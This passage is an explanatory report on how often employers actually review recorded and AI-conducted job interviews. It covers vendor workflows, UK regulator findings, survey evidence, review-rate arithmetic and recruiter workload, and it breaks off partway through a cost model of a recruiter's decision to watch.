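# Human Review of Recorded Automated Job Interviews

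## What is a recorded automated interview, and where can a person review it?

A recorded automated interview is a job interview that an applicant completes with software instead of a human interviewer. The applicant answers by video, voice or text, and the software records the answers and often scores them. Employers mostly use these interviews in the first round of hiring, when a vacancy can have far more applicants than recruiters have time to meet.

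The term "recorded automated interview" covers two formats. In a *recorded interview*, which researchers call an asynchronous interview, the applicant answers set questions on video or audio with no interviewer present. An *AI interviewer* is software that holds a spoken or written conversation with the applicant, asks follow-up questions and keeps a recording or transcript. For both, the employer usually buys the software from a specialist company, the *vendor*.

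Vendors and employers usually say that a person makes the hiring decision. HireVue, a Utah vendor whose clients include Walmart and Deloitte, uses the slogan "AI Informs. Humans decide." on its web page *Better hiring science means better hiring results*. That slogan fits both a recruiter who watches twenty minutes of video before rejecting a candidate and one who selects everyone below a cut-off and clicks "reject". The argument over human review is about the difference between these two practices.

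### One applicant's path

HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes the process in enough detail to follow one applicant through it. HireVue prepared the statement with outside lawyers and consultants, partly to help employers meet their data protection duties. This is the company's own account, and other vendors' products may work differently.

The employer sends the applicant a link. Before any AI scoring, the applicant sees a consent statement describing where and why the employer uses AI and how the hiring team makes the final decision. Applicants who opt out of AI scoring answer the same questions, and a recruiter rates their answers by hand. The system also flags an answer for human review when it picks up too little speech to score. For everyone else, HireVue states only that the employer's staff are "always able" to watch the videos. Applicants can therefore count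 on human review most when the software has not scored their answers.

The applicant then records the interview. A typical HireVue assessment has four to six video questions and two or three short games, and takes 15 to 25 minutes. The employer decides how long applicants may prepare and whether they may retry an answer. *Will an AI Bot Decide if You Get That Job?* (Phan Nay, 2025) describes the experience of Mimi Berger, who applied for a server's job at a Vancouver restaurant. A question appeared next to a timer counting down from 30. She answered it and two more, and the interview ended. She never heard back. "I felt screened out," she said, but she could not tell from the experience whether a person, a program or nobody had reviewed her answers.

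Speech-to-text software then turns the sound into a transcript. HireVue uses software from the company Rev.ai and reports that, in its own tests on US English, the software got fewer than 10% of words wrong on average, compared with an estimated 5–10% for human transcribers. HireVue (2025), a one-page product description, adds that the company also transcribes recorded interviews that no AI scores, so an employer can have a transcript without buying scoring.

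HireVue scores only the transcript. It has 19 language models, one for each competency it measures, such as adaptability or problem solving. Each model converts the transcribed answer into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A second, statistical model turns those numbers into a rating on a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert", with a written description of each level. HireVue trained the models on the judgments of about 60 human raters, two or three of whom scored each answer. It designed the statistical model both to match the raters and to reduce score differences between demographic groups.

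HireVue reports an average correlation of 0.69 between its scores and the expert ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scores therefore account for about half of the variation in the ratings (0.69 squared is 0.48), so a trained person and the software would still differ on many individual answers. The correlation also doesn't show how well the scores predict job performance.

The models do not use the applicant's face, body language, surroundings or tone of voice. Older accounts of HireVue often describe facial analysis because the models once used it. The company announced in January 2021 that it had removed that component, as Maurer (2021) reported in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. A person who watches the video today therefore sees and hears much that did not affect the score.

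The recruiter gets a *suitability score*, which is a number, colour or tier that software gives an applicant based on their answers. According to an undated help page, HireVue adds up the competency ratings and converts the total into a percentile, so a score of 75 means the interview scored higher than 75% of the others in the employer's pool. The same answers could therefore be in the top tier among weak applicants and the middle tier among strong ones. The recruiter's report lists the competencies, the applicant's result on each, and an overall result relative to other applicants for the position. HireVue recommends that employers turn result tiers on and numeric scores off, in which case the recruiter may see little more of the overall result than "top", "middle" or "bottom".

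What happens then is up to the employer, which sets the thresholds. The help page recommends reviewing interviews from the top tier down. A more specific workflow appears in a chart in HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2026), a file that the company posted in January 2026 but that carries a 2022 copyright:

- Top tier (67–100%): the recruiter advances the applicant. The chart has no viewing step.
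- Middle tier (36–66%): the recruiter views the interview, then advances, holds or rejects the applicant.
- Low tier (0–33%): the recruiter views the interview "if volumes are insufficient", then holds or rejects the applicant.

"Insufficient" presumably means that the higher tiers have not yielded enough people. If so, an employer with plenty of good scores never opens a low-tier recording. If a recruiter does open one, the chart offers no direct route to the next round. The chart is a vendor's template, not evidence of what any particular employer did. But it directs human effort to the middle of the ranking, even though, according to the help page, successful employees can turn up in the bottom tier, while "that is statistically less likely".

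### What changes with an AI interviewer

AI interviewers vary more than recorded interviews do. SHRM's *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, a July 2026 feature from the US association for human resources staff, describes systems that work by chat, voice or video, rephrase confusing questions, or switch languages partway through. The vendor Tenzo AI recommends voice-only phone calls for nurses, truck drivers and machinists, because busy people answer a phone more readily than they open a video link. A person reviewing those interviews has only sound and text to work from.

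Much of the record can come from software, as in HireVue's own version. According to HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*, language models from OpenAI generate the questions, hold the conversation and write a summary, a second company's system transcribes the speech, and a third company's system scores the applicant's English. The English score uses fluency and pronunciation. HireVue's assurance that it scores only the words applies to its recorded interviews, not to this product.

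Follow-up questions also make the reviewer's job harder. In a recorded interview, every applicant for a job answers the same questions, so a recruiter can play ten answers to question three and compare them. In a conversation, two applicants may have answered different questions, and a confusing question may have led to a weak answer. Anyone checking the score therefore needs to review the questions as well as the answers.

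### What "a human reviewed it" can mean

An employer that claims human review could mean any of six things. The table runs from the most thorough to the least.

| What the person examines | Which errors that can expose |
|---|---|
| The whole recording | Errors in transcription, scoring or summary, and faults in the sound |
| Part of the recording | The same errors, but only in the answers the person plays |
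| The transcript | Scores that do not fit the words; transcription errors only where the text reads oddly |
| An AI-written summary | Scores that clash with the summary, but nothing that the summary leaves out |
| The score or tier alone | Clashes with other documents, such as the résumé |
| A list of applicants, approved as a batch | Odd totals, such as a cut-off that rejects nearly everyone |

Only the first three rows are *review* in the strict sense, where a person examines the applicant's own answers, in a recording or transcript, before the decision. The last three rows also involve a person, and may well involve a decision, but that person has only the software's output.

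The quality of a check depends largely on how much evidence the reviewer uses that the software has not already processed. Suppose an applicant says "I defused the argument" and the transcript has "I refused the argument". The scoring model and any summary are then based on the wrong sentence. A recruiter who plays the recording hears the right word, and one who reads the transcript may guess it from the context, but one who sees only "bottom tier" cannot find the mistake.

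Other errors are easier to find. Another HireVue help page warns that the algorithm may be unable to properly score a very unusual answer, such as one full of technical detail or industry jargon, and that a recruiter will notice specifics the model misses. A reader who knows the job can probably find that kind of error from the transcript alone. Each HireVue competency rating generally comes from a single question, except communication, which draws on the whole interview, so a recruiter who watches only part of a recording and skips a question leaves one rating entirely unchecked.

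AI-generated summaries deserve particular caution. HireVue offers a feature that uses Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to summarise interview transcripts and write explanations of the scores. A recruiter who sees a low score and then reads a fluent explanation of it may feel that two sources agree, when both came from the same transcript. SHRM has a similar concern that hiring managers may treat the narrative an AI interviewer generates as the decision itself.

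Measuring human review takes two rates. The *review rate* is the share of applicants whose answers a person examined before the decision. It needs to be calculated separately for the applicants the employer advanced and those it rejected. If 1,000 people apply and the employer watches only the recordings of the 200 it advances, the overall review rate is 20%, but the rate is 100% among those advanced and zero among those rejected. The *override rate* is the share of the software's recommendations that the human reviewer reverses. A low override rate may mean that the recommendations were good or that the reviewer wasn't trying.

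A human check can also fail in two ways. *Rubber-stamping* is formally approving the software's result without considering whether it is right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available information contradicts it. A log of opened recordings would reveal many cases of rubber-stamping, because the reviewer may never have opened the file, but it would not reveal automation bias, because a reviewer may watch the whole recording and still defer to the score.

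In UK and EU data protection law, a *solely automated decision* is one based only on automated processing, and special safeguards apply to it. In the UK, a decision falls outside that category if it has *meaningful human involvement*, which means that a person can really influence the decision before it applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Some US rules require a *bias audit*, which tests whether a tool's scores or selection rates differ between groups such as sexes or races, but a tool can pass one without anyone having looked at any applicant's answers.

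### How many people go through this

The most recent survey figures come from *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026) by Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software and so has an interest in the subject. Greenhouse surveyed 2,950 active job seekers in five countries. The 63% refers only to the 1,200 US respondents, and was up 13 percentage points in six months. The share was lower in Germany (57%, Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring*, 2026), the UK (47%, HR Grapevine's *Making a bad system worse*, 2026) and Ireland (36%, Irish Tech News' *AI interviews in Ireland are failing candidates*). Greenhouse's announcement of the survey does not split the 63% between AI interviewers and recorded interviews that software scored afterwards.

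Among US respondents who had experienced AI evaluation, 70% said that nobody had clearly told them about it before their most recent AI interview, and about one in five found out only once the interview had started. Of those who completed an AI interview, 28% moved forward, 13% received a formal rejection, and 51% had no outcome. Greenhouse divides this last group into 38% who never heard back and 13% who were still waiting. Burleigh (2026), in *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round*, points out that the survey has no comparison figure for human interviewers, who also leave applicants without a reply. The survey measured what applicants experienced and remembered, so it could not show whether anyone opened their recordings. Among US respondents, 38% said they wanted to know that a human reviews the AI's evaluation before any decision.

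HireVue handles a large number of interviews, but the exact number is unclear, and the figures all come from the company. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told Phan Nay in March 2025 that employers were using HireVue for an estimated one million interviews a month. In a February 2025 press release, HireVue (2025) claimed a total of over 70 million video interviews, while the 2025 Explainability Statement gives the total as "more than 40 million". The lower figure may be out of date.

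AI does not score every recorded interview. The statement with the 2022 copyright lists 26 million video interviews and 5 million AI-based assessments, and those assessments include games. At that point, at least, software had scored a minority of the interviews HireVue hosted.

Employers' answers also suggest more caution than the applicant survey does. *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (Lai and Hooley, 2025) analysed responses from 155 UK employers of graduates, school leavers and interns, who had handled more than 1.8 million applications in a year and received an average of 140 for each graduate vacancy. AI use in selection was "very rare". It was most common in game-based assessments, where only 15% of employers used it. Fixed-rule automation was more common. *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), from the Institute of Student Employers, which commissioned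 the survey, reports that 57% had fully automated their numerical reasoning tests. An applicant rejected by a fixed pass mark may well call it rejection by AI, which could explain part of the gap between the two surveys. The UK data are also a year older, and 62% of the employers expected to use AI in recruitment in future.

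## How often do employers review the recordings?

No vendor, employer, court or regulator appears to have published figures on how often recruiters open recorded interviews, either overall or separately for the applicants they advance and those they reject. The available evidence consists of one regulator's study, several loosely worded surveys, and statements by employers and vendors. Most of it suggests that recruiters look at the answers of applicants who score well and often skip those of applicants who score badly.

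The lack of a figure for how often employers review recordings is odd, because the interview software could log every playback and vendors publish many other statistics. HireVue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026), based on a survey of more than 3,100 hiring managers, gives the share of HR leaders who use AI at least weekly (77%) and the share who trust AI systems overall (41%). It does not report how many recordings those managers watched.

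In autumn 2026, Greenhouse polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) gives the main results. Of those polled, 52% said their organisation already used structured AI interviews, and 54% said such interviews helped them evaluate more candidates than they could screen manually. If staff could not have screened them all, software presumably did some of the evaluating alone, but the published results again don't show how much.

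Some employers may not know how often they review the recordings. TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* argues that a company should be able to reconstruct what the software highlighted and what the recruiter reviewed, and warns that it might not be able to. The article is a trade journalist's argument and includes no count of the employers affected.

The largest data set on automated screening doesn't show how often employers review recordings either, because applicants played online games instead of recording interviews. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The applications all went through one vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. A model marked each one "recommend" or "do not recommend", and on average 41.8% were marked "do not recommend".

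The paper describes those applicants as "likely to be rejected without consideration by a human", but its data include only the model's scores and recommendations, not what recruiters did with them. The researchers relied instead on earlier work and on the number of applications. The average position received 2,404, which they judged too many for people to review by hand. This is a good reason to doubt that employers reviewed every application, but it doesn't show how many low scorers they reviewed, if any. A footnote cites an earlier finding that, when there were fewer applications, employers shortlisted between 18% and 31% of applicants ranked in the bottom half.

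### What the UK regulator found

The best evidence comes from *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" for part of the process.

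Most of the employers disagreed with that description and told the ICO that their tools supported decisions but did not make them. According to *Meaningful human involvement*, the chapter of the ICO's report on this question, they usually argued that they required hiring managers to review the scores, generally on a dashboard, and then select by hand the candidates who go through to the next stage.

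Even if this is accurate, it describes people reading scores. A manager could follow the procedure without opening any applicant's answers, so it would not count as review in the sense used here.

The ICO also found that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. It "frequently saw evidence" that managers were unlikely to review either the scores or the responses of lower-scoring candidates. Managers prioritized the highest scorers, and for the rest they rubber-stamped the score or, in some cases, did not intervene at all.

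One case study shows how this can happen at an employer with sensible rules. The tool asks candidates questions and gives each one an overall score of red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see the score and a copy of every candidate's responses. The manager's training says to review all the scores. In practice, the manager:

- looks at the green candidates first;
- may review some of the amber ones;
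- only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

The ICO treats the rejections of red-rated candidates as rubber-stamped, and so legally as solely automated decisions, even though the manager could see the answers, was instructed to look at all the scores, and personally clicked the button. An outsider who checked only the written procedure and the final click would have concluded that a person made the decision about every candidate.

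The case also shows that one hiring round can contain two processes. A manager considers a successful candidate's score, profile and responses, while another candidate is rejected on a low score alone. An employer who accurately describes only the first process can give the false impression that every candidate was reviewed as carefully.

In 2024 the ICO audited companies that develop recruitment software. It noted that employers could use suitability scores to make decisions, even though many providers had not designed or marketed the tools for that purpose. The later evidence from employers suggested that this was happening.

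The study is a limited measure of review rates. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO calls the work "not an audit or investigation". The study does not report how many employers had managers who skipped low scorers, or what share of applicants had answers that went unread. It also did not examine what happened to applicants. The ICO's *Key findings* describes the results as a snapshot and names no employers or tools.

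The tools also varied. Some scored CVs and written applications, some games or psychometric tests, and some written answers or the transcripts of in-person and video interviews. Others assessed the language, tone and content of speech in video interviews to predict personality. The ICO did not report separately on recorded interviews. The tool in the red, amber and green case comes close to a recorded interview because it asks questions and keeps the responses, but a game produces no answer that a manager could read. The finding about low scorers may therefore hold more strongly for some tools than for others.

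It is hard to say which way the choice of employers biases the findings. A company that doubts its own practices has good reason not to volunteer to talk to its regulator, so the participants may be more careful than average. But the ICO set out to examine major employers and recruitment platforms, and it mostly saw the tools used for graduate jobs and jobs with many applicants. The study was unlikely to include a small firm that receives twelve videos and watches them all. It therefore supports a claim about large-scale hiring in the UK better than a claim about all employers.

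In large-scale hiring, though, how an employer treats rejected applicants affects nearly everyone who applies. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to complete an assessment. If it fills every role from these applicants, 99% of them don't get a job.

### What surveys show about automatic rejection

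The ICO supports its finding with a survey by Zinc, a UK company that sells background checks on job candidates. According to the ICO, 37% of 1,000 UK-based HR and talent professionals "automated rejections entirely". The wording in the original report is weaker, so the survey is not as strong evidence as the ICO's description suggests.

The ICO's footnote cites a trade news article, The Global Recruiter's *AI used by 73 per cent of Recruiters*, which says that over a third "automate rejections entirely". *The robots are hiring* (Jones, 2025), published on 22 October 2025, contains almost identical sentences, so both outlets probably worked from the same press release. Zinc's survey report, *How to Lose a Candidate in 10 Days*, says only that "37% use AI to reject candidates". *10 recruiting stats you need to help improve your candidate journey* (Kampen, 2025), a post on Zinc's website, makes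 the same weaker claim.

The two wordings can describe different practices. A recruiter might "use AI to reject" by having software rank the candidates, then reading the lowest-ranked applications before turning them down. Another might make every decision personally and have software write and send the rejection emails; Zinc's report recommends automated rejection emails as a courtesy to candidates. Only a third kind of recruiter, who lets the software reject people with nobody involved, has automated rejection entirely. The 37% could include all three.

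Zinc's figures also call for caution because its report does not explain how the company found its respondents or print the question they answered. The report gives the share of recruiters who think benefits can make up for lower pay as 44% in one place and 46% in another. The headline figure of 73% also seems to have changed meaning by the time it reached the press. Kampen attaches it to people who used AI "because it's a business priority", while only 15% of respondents said they used no AI at all. Zinc sells an automated service, and its report encourages readers to automate more of their hiring, but it also advises them to use screening to prioritise CVs rather than reject them, and to check regularly what the software turns down.

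A second survey produced a much higher figure. According to Workplace Journal's *AI now plays decisive role in hiring process, study finds* (2026), MyPerfectResume, a company that helps people write résumés, surveyed 1,000 hiring managers. The survey found that 73% of employers used AI in hiring decisions, and 65% of hiring managers reported that AI automatically rejected applicants before review.

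The news item doesn't make clear what the 65% is a share of. If it is a share of all 1,000 managers, then about nine in ten of the employers that use AI in hiring let it reject people automatically (65 divided by 73 is 0.89). If it is a share of only the managers whose employers use AI, the share of all managers is about 47% (0.65 × 0.73). Both results are hard to reconcile with Lai and Hooley's finding that few UK graduate employers used AI in selection. The surveys covered different people at different times, but gaps this large suggest that respondents also interpreted the questions differently.

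Simple screening questions are a likely source of confusion. The ICO found employers using yes/no "kill questions" to filter out applicants who had no legal right to work in the UK or lacked a required qualification. The ICO does not regard the outcome as a decision, because the system only applies a fixed rule, but a hiring manager filling in a survey could easily count it as automatic rejection.

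The surveys also don't separate interviews from other stages of hiring. According to Greenhouse's autumn figures, 97% of applications never reach a conversation. If that is roughly right, most automatic rejection happens before anyone would record an interview, and a manager who reports automatic rejection may be thinking of CVs. Both surveys also count respondents rather than applicants, so a manager who lets software reject five people a year counts the same as one who lets it reject 50,000.

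The two surveys therefore make it plausible that many employers let software reject some applicants without any human review. They aren't enough to estimate, even roughly, how often employers review recorded interviews.

### What vendors and employers claim

Vendors usually answer concerns about automatic rejection by saying that a person decides. Dina Taylor, HireVue's chief evangelist, told Greta Reich of USA Today that the software brings out information from candidates' answers "so that you can make that decision". In the 2026 article, which Money Talks News republished, Reich adds that a human recruiter always makes the final decision.

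Like HireVue's slogan, this claim doesn't show how often employers review the recordings. To show that a person paid attention to applicants' answers, a vendor would have to report what the recruiter opened first.

Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers on the pymetrics study, told Reich that she doubted many recruiters were looking at applicants with low AI scores. She described the human in the loop as "part of how companies sort of legally defend themselves". Creel has studied this kind of software closely, but her data did not cover recruiters' behaviour, so this is an informed opinion.

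Greenhouse urges employers that use AI interviews to adopt a more specific safeguard, a "human review checkpoint" where a recruiter reviews the AI-generated scores before any candidate advances or is declined. A recruiter would then see every score, but could still complete the review without reading an answer. The procedures that employers described to the ICO have the same weakness.

Product design also limits what recruiters can examine. In September 2026, Amazon launched Connect Talent, an AI hiring service for high-volume jobs in areas such as retail and security. According to Reich, recruiters see only assessment scores, transcripts and AI summaries, with no names attached. They would therefore have to review interviews by reading the transcripts, so counting how often recruiters play recordings would miss this review.

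In *Behind the Scenes*, Srividya Gopani, co-founder of Interviewer.AI, which sells AI video interviews, says companies do watch the recordings, "Yes but selectively". She writes that recruiters usually do not watch every recording, especially when a job has hundreds or thousands of applicants. They are more likely to watch when the AI has already shortlisted someone, when the job is at middle or senior level, or when they are choosing among finalists. She advises applicants to stand out enough to reach the shortlist, "where human review becomes more likely".

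Gopani gives no figures, and the article is marketing. It is partly meant to reassure applicants, and a promise that somebody watches everything would reassure them more, so her admission that this doesn't always happen is more believable. But Interviewer.AI also sells its product as a way to save recruiters time, so it has little reason to understate how much watching the product replaces.

Some employers have said that their own staff watch the recordings, though the best-known examples date from 2021. For *Want a job?* (O'Brien, 2021), the Associated Press asked numerous large companies about their use of HireVue, and most declined to discuss it. Atlanta's school district, a HireVue customer since 2014, said it relied on 50 human recruiters to score recorded interviews. Target, the US retailer, said its own employees watched and evaluated the videos without relying on HireVue's algorithms.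 HireVue said at the time that most of its customers did not use its AI-based assessments.

These statements are good evidence that some employers watch the recordings. But neither employer gave a review rate or explicitly said that staff watched every recording to the end, and O'Brien does not report any independent check. Both were also describing a process in which the software did not score candidates' suitability. Without a score, a recruiter has to watch or read an answer to learn anything from it. A score removes that need, so what Atlanta and Target did in 2021 is a poor guide to what an employer with AI scoring does in 2026.

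Field experiments by Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2026) and by Avery, Ip and colleagues provide another counterexample, because both had human recruiters assess real job applicants' interviews. Employers can evidently have people assess many interviews when the procedure requires it, though a research project gives recruiters an unusual reason to do the work.

Applicants can't check any of these claims. WBUR's *How AI is changing the job marketplace* (2025) describes Kendiana Colin, a student in Ohio who applied for a summer sales job at a StretchLab gym in 2025 and was interviewed by an AI bot. After a couple of ordinary questions, the bot began repeating the words "vertical bar pilates". Colin had been told that the interview would go to a manager for review, but a few weeks later she had heard nothing. Anyone who played the recording would have noticed the fault within seconds,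 but the employer's silence doesn't prove that nobody watched it, because the manager may have done so and decided not to reply.

### Why one average misleads

Even if a vendor or an employer published a review rate, a single figure could hide what applicants most want to know. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants, advances 100 and rejects 900. Recruiters watch the recordings of all 100 advanced applicants and 18 of the rejected ones.

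| Group | Applicants | Recordings watched | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Rejected | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 118 | 11.8% |

The overall review rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by group size: 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 2% = 11.8%. Neither group's own rate is close to this average, because the employer in the example reviews the recordings of every applicant who advances and of only 1 in 50 rejected applicants.

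Quite different behaviour can produce the same average. If recruiters picked 118 recordings at random, they would watch about 12 from people they advance and 106 from people they reject. The overall figure would still be 11.8%, but a rejected applicant would be almost six times as likely to have had a review. Recruiters would also advance 88 people without watching their recordings, which few would want to do.

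The average also rises when an employer advances more applicants. If the employer advances 400 applicants, watches all their recordings, and still watches only 2% of those from the 600 it rejects, the overall review rate rises to 41.2%. This makes the employer look far more diligent, even though rejected applicants are no more likely to have had anyone look at their answers.

The example may also explain why recruiters and applicants describe the same process so differently. Recruiters watch many interviews, and 100 of the 118 recordings they watch in the example (85%) belong to people who advance. A recruiter can therefore truthfully say "I always watch the video before I put someone forward," while a critic can truthfully say that hardly any rejected applicants' recordings are watched.

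Splitting the review rate in two may still hide differences within a group. If the 900 rejected applicants consist of 250 with amber scores and 650 with red ones, and all 18 reviewed recordings come from the amber group, the review rate is 7.2% for amber and zero for red. A reader who saw only the combined rate of 2% could think the lowest scorers had a small chance of review when they had none.

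Another problem is that a review rate based only on formal rejections leaves out applicants who never receive an answer. In Greenhouse's earlier survey of job seekers, far more US respondents never heard back after an AI interview than received a formal rejection. Recruiters may well review this larger group's recordings the least.

### Who is "rarely" true of?

The evidence that employers rarely review recordings is strongest for low-scoring applicants when software scores the answers and the job has many candidates. The ICO heard about this pattern from employers, and Gopani describes it from the vendor's side. HireVue's workflow chart also directs recruiters away from the bottom tier. The agreement among these sources, which have different interests, justifies saying that employers often don't review these applicants' recordings. "Rarely" is a reasonable reading of "unlikely to review",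 but no published evidence distinguishes a review rate of 2% from one of 15%.

The claim is probably false for applicants near the top of the ranking. The ICO describes managers weighing up successful candidates' responses, and Gopani says that recruiters often watch the people on the shortlist. Some top scorers may still advance without anyone watching their recordings, as they could under HireVue's chart. Applicants in the middle, such as the amber ones in the ICO's case study, are probably watched less often than those at the top but more often than those at the bottom.

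There is little reason to believe the claim that people don't watch the recordings when no software has scored them. The only direct testimony is employers' own accounts from 2021, but it suggests that people did watch. The claim also seems less likely to hold for small applicant pools and senior jobs, according to Gopani and the shortlisting figures that Bommasani and colleagues cite.

There is less evidence about AI interviewers than about recorded interviews. More than half of the respondents in Greenhouse's autumn poll said their organisation already used AI interviewers, but the ICO, which finished gathering its evidence in January 2026, did not report on them as a separate category. There is also less evidence for the United States than for the UK, because no US regulator appears to have published a comparable study of how employers treat low scorers.

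## Why do recordings go unwatched?

The best-documented causes are heavy workloads and software that sorts applicants by score. Weak incentives, missing feedback and unclear responsibility probably matter too, but this is mostly inference. No study appears to have asked recruiters why they left particular recorded interviews unopened.

The most direct evidence is a remark in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), which reports two hiring experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform with its own AI interviewer. Recruiters on micro1 receive a report with skill ratings, a score out of 100, and a link to the video and full transcript. The paper notes in brackets that this link is "most typically not used by recruiters". It gives no count, but two of its four authors are affiliated with micro1 and were well placed to know. The remark isn't limited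 to low scorers, so even successful applicants on this platform may often advance without anyone opening their video or transcript.

### How long would it take to watch everything?

*How asynchronous video interviews are used in practice* (Dunlop, Holtrop and Wee, 2022) covers 627,999 candidates and about 2.55 million recorded answers from an Australian vendor. Most interviews had four or five questions, and candidates typically had two minutes to answer each one, so a typical interview runs to about ten minutes at most.

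If every applicant in the ICO's example of a drive with 10,000 applications recorded a ten-minute interview, the viewing time would be:

10,000 × 10 minutes = 100,000 minutes ≈ 1,667 hours ≈ 42 forty-hour weeks

Watching the videos would take one recruiter most of a year, or a team of five more than eight weeks, with no other work. Playing them at double speed would halve the time, while taking notes would add to it. Some hiring drives are far larger. In 2025, 360,000 people applied for 2,600 internships at Goldman Sachs, according to Money Talks News' *It's a 'Paradox'*. At ten minutes per applicant, reviewing them would take 60,000 hours, or about 29 years of forty-hour weeks.

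AI interviews can take even longer, and those in the micro1 experiments lasted 30 to 40 minutes. In the first experiment, no recruiter had more than 266 candidates, which Aka and colleagues considered few enough to evaluate every application in detail. But a recruiter who has time to read every report can still lack time to watch every recording, because 266 interviews of 35 minutes would take 155 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

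Recruiters' accounts support the workload explanation. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) reports on a half-day workshop with 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers, who described making decisions in "time-poor settings" with limited resources for detailed reviews. For *Opportunities and challenges of asynchronous video interviews* (2025), İlhan, Kümbül Güler and colleagues interviewed 15 HR professionals in Türkiye who used recorded interviews. One said it was hard to find time to watch 30 videos in a day, because the employer filled the time the technology saved with other tasks. Another had watched videos at 3 a.m. and again at 6 a.m. during a busy project.

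However, these people did watch the videos. Only four of the 15 had AI support, so most of them had no score to use instead. Fifteen people are too few to show what is typical, but their accounts suggest that recruiters with heavy workloads leave recordings unwatched mainly when they have another way to decide.

Workload also can't explain every case, because many applicant pools are small. The median interview in the Australian data had only ten candidates, or about 100 minutes of viewing. Most candidates, though, were in larger pools. If each of the 12,105 interview templates in the data counts as one interview, the smaller half had at most ten candidates each, or about 60,500 people in total, which is less than 10% of all candidates. The larger half must have averaged more than 90 candidates each, or at least 15 hours of viewing. Lack of time is therefore a weak explanation for unwatched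 recordings in the typical interview, but a better one for the recordings of most candidates.

HireVue's figures also make the task look more manageable on average. Its estimated one million interviews a month, spread over the 1,150 customers that Phan Nay reports, come to about 870 per customer. At ten minutes each, watching them would take 145 hours a month, which is roughly one full-time job. The load is surely very uneven, but many large employers could afford one more recruiter.

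Lack of time doesn't explain why an employer would watch *none* of the recordings of its low scorers. Checking 100 of them would take about 17 hours, even in a hiring drive with 10,000 applicants.

### More applications and smaller teams

The number of US candidates per open role on LinkedIn doubled in four years, according to LinkedIn research cited in Entrepreneur's *Job-Seekers Are Facing a ‘Jarring’ New Interview Experience*. The same article cites a technical recruiter who told CNBC that companies have often reduced their recruiting teams after years of layoffs. SHRM also reports that application volumes have soared and hiring teams are smaller than they were a few years ago, and it attributes part of the increase to applicants using AI. Neither article says how much the teams shrank. If applications doubled while a team lost a fifth of its staff, each recruiter would have two and a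 half times as many applications to handle (2 ÷ 0.8).

Interview software helps recruiters deal with the pile of recordings, but it also adds to it. Staff time limits how many live interviews an employer can hold. Software removes that limit, so an employer can easily end up with more recorded interviews than its staff could watch. An executive at the vendor Joveo told SHRM that AI interviewers can evaluate every qualified candidate, whereas recruiters would speak to only a small percentage.

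Aka and colleagues conclude that AI interviews "move the cost of screening from firms to applicants". An applicant spends the same half-hour whether or not anyone watches the recording. *The Unintended Effects of Recruitment Technology* adds that many people asked to do these interviews have little chance of getting the job at that stage. But some of them would not have been interviewed at all under the old system, and the software gives them a chance to score well enough for a person to notice them.

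### How a ranked list decides who is looked at

Employers buy scoring software largely to avoid watching every interview. HireVue lists saving recruiter time among the purposes of its score, and the ICO describes automated recruitment processes as "explicitly designed to reduce human labour". An employer that watched every recording in full would lose much of that saving.

The software saves time by ranking the applicants. Suppose 300 people apply, the recruiter needs 20 for the next round, and she accepts half of those she watches. If she starts with the highest score and works down, she can stop after 40 recordings. The other 260 go unwatched because she already has enough people, not because she judged those applicants unsuitable.

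If the recruiter watched 40 of the 300 recordings in random order, each applicant would have a 13% chance of being seen. When she sorts by score, she never reaches the bottom 260. If she trusts the scores and accepts 80% of the people she watches, she stops after 25.

Something similar may have happened in the second micro1 experiment, in which 34,493 people applied for a junior engineering job. Some applicants had an AI interview and others went through conventional screening. Aka and colleagues write that "heuristic filtering is unavoidable" when recruiters have thousands of applications. Recruiters with AI reports could concentrate on candidates who had finished the interview and passed the platform's threshold.

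Colours make the cut-off more visible. By default, HireVue divides the ranking into equal thirds of red, yellow and green, so about a third of applicants are red even if the whole pool is strong. Employers can change the number, size and names of the bands. Dunlop and colleagues found that employers' interview design settings, such as preparation time and whether candidates could re-record an answer, were highly consistent with the platform's defaults. Employers may also keep the defaults for how a dashboard sorts and colours the results, but that is only an inference from this finding.

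Very small pools can go unranked, at least at first. HireVue needs at least 11 scorable interviews before it starts to score and compare candidates. With ten candidates, the median in the Australian data, its software would produce no ranking, and a recruiter would have to find another way to choose.

Some employers let the software act on the score. HireVue states on an undated help page that customers "often" use automated actions to advance or reject candidates according to their score. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that a score below a set threshold may lead to rejection before a human recruiter can review the application. In that case, the recording goes unwatched because the employer ruled out a review when it set the threshold, possibly months before the applicant applied, rather than because a recruiter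 neglected it.

On the other side, the same help page refers to "customers that review videos (most)", although it also gives instructions for customers that don't. HireVue provides no figure to support "most", and a customer that watches only its green candidates would still count as reviewing videos. Many low scorers' recordings could therefore go unwatched even if the statement is true.

### What does a recruiter gain by watching?

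A simple rule can describe the choice. A recruiter watches a recording if

*p* × *G* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that watching changes the decision, *G* is the gain to the recruiter if it does, and *c* is the cost of the recruiter's time. If an hour costs £30, a ten-minute recording costs £5. The other figures below are invented to show how the rule works.

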